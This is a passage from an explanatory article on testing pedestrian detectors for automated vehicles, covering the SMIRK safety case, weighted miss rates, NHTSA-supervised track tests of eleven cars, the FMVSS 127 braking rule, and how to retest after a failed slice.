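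SMIRK also defines a miss more narrowly than usual. It counts only people with no box at all, so a badly placed box counts as a false positive and not also as a miss. Of the 512 false positives in the slice of children, 507 involved children more than 80 metres away, outside the range the requirements cover.

Engineers from a separate company ran the final test on images that the developers had never used. This is good practice, but the 202,712 pictures of pedestrians show only three digital figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a road worker. The test results are therefore strong evidence only for those three figures, and weak evidence for other pedestrians.

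Finally, the team drove the simulated car through 25 scenarios with a pedestrian. SMIRK braked every time and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. Both count as passes because the requirement is only to start braking when a collision is imminent.

The developers admit that the lack of other objects makes the test for false alarms too easy, that all pedestrians share one radar signature, and that they haven't analysed how well the safety case would transfer to a real car.

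### How much a passed test supports the claim

Burton and colleagues, whose experiment with covered legs came up earlier, separate the test result from the claim it is meant to support. In simplified form, their argument is:

$$E(s)>m\;\Rightarrow\;P\big(G(i,M(i))\mid A(i)\big)>\rho$$

On the left, *E*(*s*) is the result on a test set *s*, and *m* is the pass mark. On the right, *A*(*i*) means that an input *i* meets the stated assumptions, such as daylight, and *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*)) means that the model's output *M*(*i*) meets the safety guarantee. The claim is that this happens with a probability above ρ. A test can establish only the left side, so the arrow from left to right needs its own justification, which they call a confidence argument.

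One part of that argument is that the test set can expose important faults, such as a detector relying too much on legs. The measurement must also relate to the danger, and a high average precision doesn't guarantee that the detector finds a person in four frames out of five. The camera or image filter in the car may also differ from the one that produced the test images.

The test set should also represent the ODD. Test images often come from the same cities and cameras as the training images, so they can have the same gaps. Even a perfectly representative set contains very few rare cases, such as people lying in the road. Any claim about untested conditions needs a further reason to expect the result to apply there.

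Burton and colleagues apply the same questions to a method that searches for harmful pixel changes around chosen images. The method can cover the area around each image thoroughly, but the result depends on which images the tester chose. The researchers recommend combining different kinds of evidence, since each has its own limits. This helps most when the weaknesses differ, because two tests on the same photographs can miss the same group of people.

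Their framework doesn't turn these judgements into a level of confidence, so two assessors could still disagree about the same evidence, but it makes their disagreement specific. With SMIRK, for instance, both could accept the 99.4% but disagree about whether three digital figures can represent all pedestrians.

### Why some misses should count more

An ordinary miss rate gives every missed pedestrian the same weight, regardless of how much danger they are in. Suppose a test set has 900 people on the pavement and 100 in the car's path, and two detectors each miss 60 people. Both have a miss rate of 6%, even if one misses only people on the pavement and the other misses only people in the car's path.

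| | Missed on the pavement | Missed in the path | Ordinary miss rate | Weighted miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 50 | 10 | 6.0% | 7.9% |
| Detector B | 58 | 2 | 6.0% | 4.1% |

The last column gives people in the path ten times the weight of the others. With *w<sub>i</sub>* as a person's weight and *m<sub>i</sub>* equal to 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the formula is:

$$\text{weighted miss rate}=\frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

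The weights could depend on distance, speed or time to collision. A filter is the extreme case, giving some people a weight of zero. The filtered log-average miss rate of Feifel and colleagues keeps the usual averaging but counts only selected kinds of error. For example, it can cover only clearly visible people in the foreground, so that many hard, distant cases don't dominate the result. SMIRK's four-second limit and the one-metre limit at the crossing are also filters.

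A filter can also hide a failure, because it relies on predicting who will be in danger. In the three seconds a car takes to cover 50 metres at 60 km/h, someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 4.5 metres. A person four metres from the crossing could therefore be on it when the car arrives, but the one-metre limit excludes them from the requirement. SMIRK assumes that the pedestrian and the car both keep their current speed and direction, so it doesn't treat a child standing at the kerb as being on a collision course until the child starts to run.

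Filters are more useful for ranking failures than for removing them from the record. Readers can see how much the result depends on a filter if the tester chooses it before the test and publishes the miss rate with and without it, along with the number of people it excludes. The same applies to weights, since the factor of ten in the table is a judgement about safety, not a measurement.

### Eleven cars on a test track

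A driver depends on the whole system, from headlights to brakes. Hsu's *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems* reports tests of eleven model-year-2020 vehicles. The US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), supervised the tests. Each vehicle approached an adult mannequin at 40 km/h by day, at night with low beams, and at night with high beams. The mannequin either crossed the road or stood or walked in the vehicle's lane with its back to the vehicle. There was no street lighting.

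The study recorded whether the collision warning went off. The table gives the number of warnings and runs for five of the vehicles.

| Vehicle | Day: crossing | Day: not crossing | Low beam: crossing | Low beam: not crossing | High beam: crossing | High beam: not crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 5 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 4 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 7 |
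| 7 | 11 of 11 | 1 of 5 | 11 of 11 | 3 of 4 | 10 of 10 | 11 of 11 |
| 8 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 7 |
| 9 | 11 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Vehicle 4 never warned of a crossing pedestrian, even by day. Vehicle 5 always warned of a crossing pedestrian but often failed to warn when the mannequin had its back to the car. Vehicles 1 and 9 warned in every run. Adding the counts for all eleven vehicles gives warnings in 92% of runs by day, 67% with low beams and 83% with high beams. Vehicles 6 and 8 account for 22 of the 50 missing warnings with low beams.

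Hsu compared crossing and not crossing with Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, and found a significant difference in 7 of 33 comparisons. A vehicle can also show no difference because it fails in both conditions. With low beams, vehicle 8 counts as consistent because it never warned. With so few runs, the test can also fail to detect large differences, such as vehicle 4's 0 of 7 against 4 of 7.

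Hsu gives the warning times as time to collision, so a higher value means an earlier warning. Hsu nevertheless concludes from the higher averages that the vehicles took longer to detect a mannequin that wasn't crossing (1.6 to 1.8 seconds by day, compared with 1.1 to 1.3 for a crossing one). Read as time to collision, the averages show that low beams delayed the warnings for crossing pedestrians to 0.7 to 0.9 seconds before impact, when the vehicle was only 8 to 10 metres away. These averages leave out the runs with no warning.

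The results don't isolate the effect of body orientation. A crossing mannequin is seen from the side, but it also moves across the image and starts outside the vehicle's path. A missing warning could result from a failure in the detector, the tracking software or the rule that triggers the warning.

### What the rules on emergency braking require

In May 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026), vehicles must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake automatically for them at up to 45 mph (72 km/h). The original deadline for most manufacturers was 1 September 2029. An industry association challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since the following month.

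On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed postponing the deadline to September 2031. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* gives September 2032 as the proposed date for small manufacturers. The change is still a proposal, although that headline and NHTSA's own, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, present it as final.

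NHTSA bases the proposed delay partly on tests in which current systems struggled at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). The agency's notice, as quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, also mentions "uncertainty in whether the fleet can comply" by the current deadline. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objects that the delay puts road users at further risk (Perez, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, 2026). Poor results at night could support either position, since they show both that manufacturers have work to do and that pedestrians are in danger now.

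Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, also tests pedestrian braking, although its ratings aren't a legal condition for selling a car. Its tests and those in the US rule both simulate a child running out from behind parked cars. Their standard mannequins are upright, so a good result doesn't show that a car would brake for someone kneeling or lying in the road.

Track tests can reveal faults that no set of images would show, because they also test the car's own headlights and camera exposure, the delay before the warning, and the brakes. SMIRK's two collisions happened even though the detector found the pedestrian at once. Conversely, a bounding box too loose to count as correct in an image test may still be good enough to make the car brake.

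Image tests can cover far more people and combinations of conditions than track tests. Even if the system gives a warning in all ten track runs, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still 26%, and all ten runs use the same mannequin. A track test also records a pass when the detection score is barely above the threshold. If the tester can save the scores and boxes from the track runs, they will also show which part of the system failed.

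### After a failed slice

The remedy depends on the cause, so the possible causes need to be separated first. If the network lacks experience with a condition, more training data may help. For the JAAD dataset, Gauerhof and colleagues suggest filming at British crossings, masking parts of pedestrians to create more occlusion, and generating images of weather conditions missing from the dataset. For the crossings, they prefer new recordings to synthetic images.

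Retraining can widen other gaps, as it did for side views when the smaller YOLOv12 was trained further on CityPersons, so the tester has to retest every slice afterward, including those that passed. Lowering the score threshold is quicker, but it adds false alarms and can't recover a person for whom the detector produced no box at any score.

Whether a second sensor reduces missed detections depends on how the system combines the two. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 10% of people, independently of each other. A system that brakes when either sensor detects someone misses 1%. One that waits for both, as SMIRK does, misses 19% but has fewer false alarms. In practice, the misses may not be independent, since a van can hide a child from both sensors.

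The developer can also narrow the ODD, for instance by excluding night or lowering the maximum speed. A car that slows by 10 km/h per second needs 50 metres to stop from 60 km/h but only 22 metres from 40 km/h. A person who is 60 pixels tall at 50 metres is about 135 pixels tall at 22 metres. In the JAAD results, this increase in height would move a fully visible person from the group with a log-average miss rate of 46.8% to the group with 8.0%.

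Narrowing the ODD works only for conditions that the car can recognise in time. The car can detect darkness and keep automated driving switched off, but it can't avoid encountering pedestrians who are wearing dark coats or have fallen. If the detector fails on such people, the developer has to improve the system or restrict it to speeds and roads where the failure does less harm.

Whatever the remedy, the retest needs pedestrians who are new to both the network and its developers. If the developers add the missed people to the training images, the network may learn those pictures without getting better at detecting other people in the same condition. Even if the developers don't train on the missed people, using them to choose between versions makes the chosen version look better than it is. Suppose 20 retrained versions all have a true miss rate of 8%, and the pass mark is a measured rate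 below 5% among 100 people. Each version has a 9% chance of passing by luck. If the results were independent, at least one would pass about 85% of the time. Testing every version on the same people makes the results partly related, which lowers that figure but doesn't remove the problem.

The developers can use the failed slice to diagnose the fault and compare fixes. Someone outside the team should keep a separate set with different people, streets and recording days, and test the chosen version on it once to decide whether it passes. If that version also fails and the developers study its misses, the next retest needs another new set.
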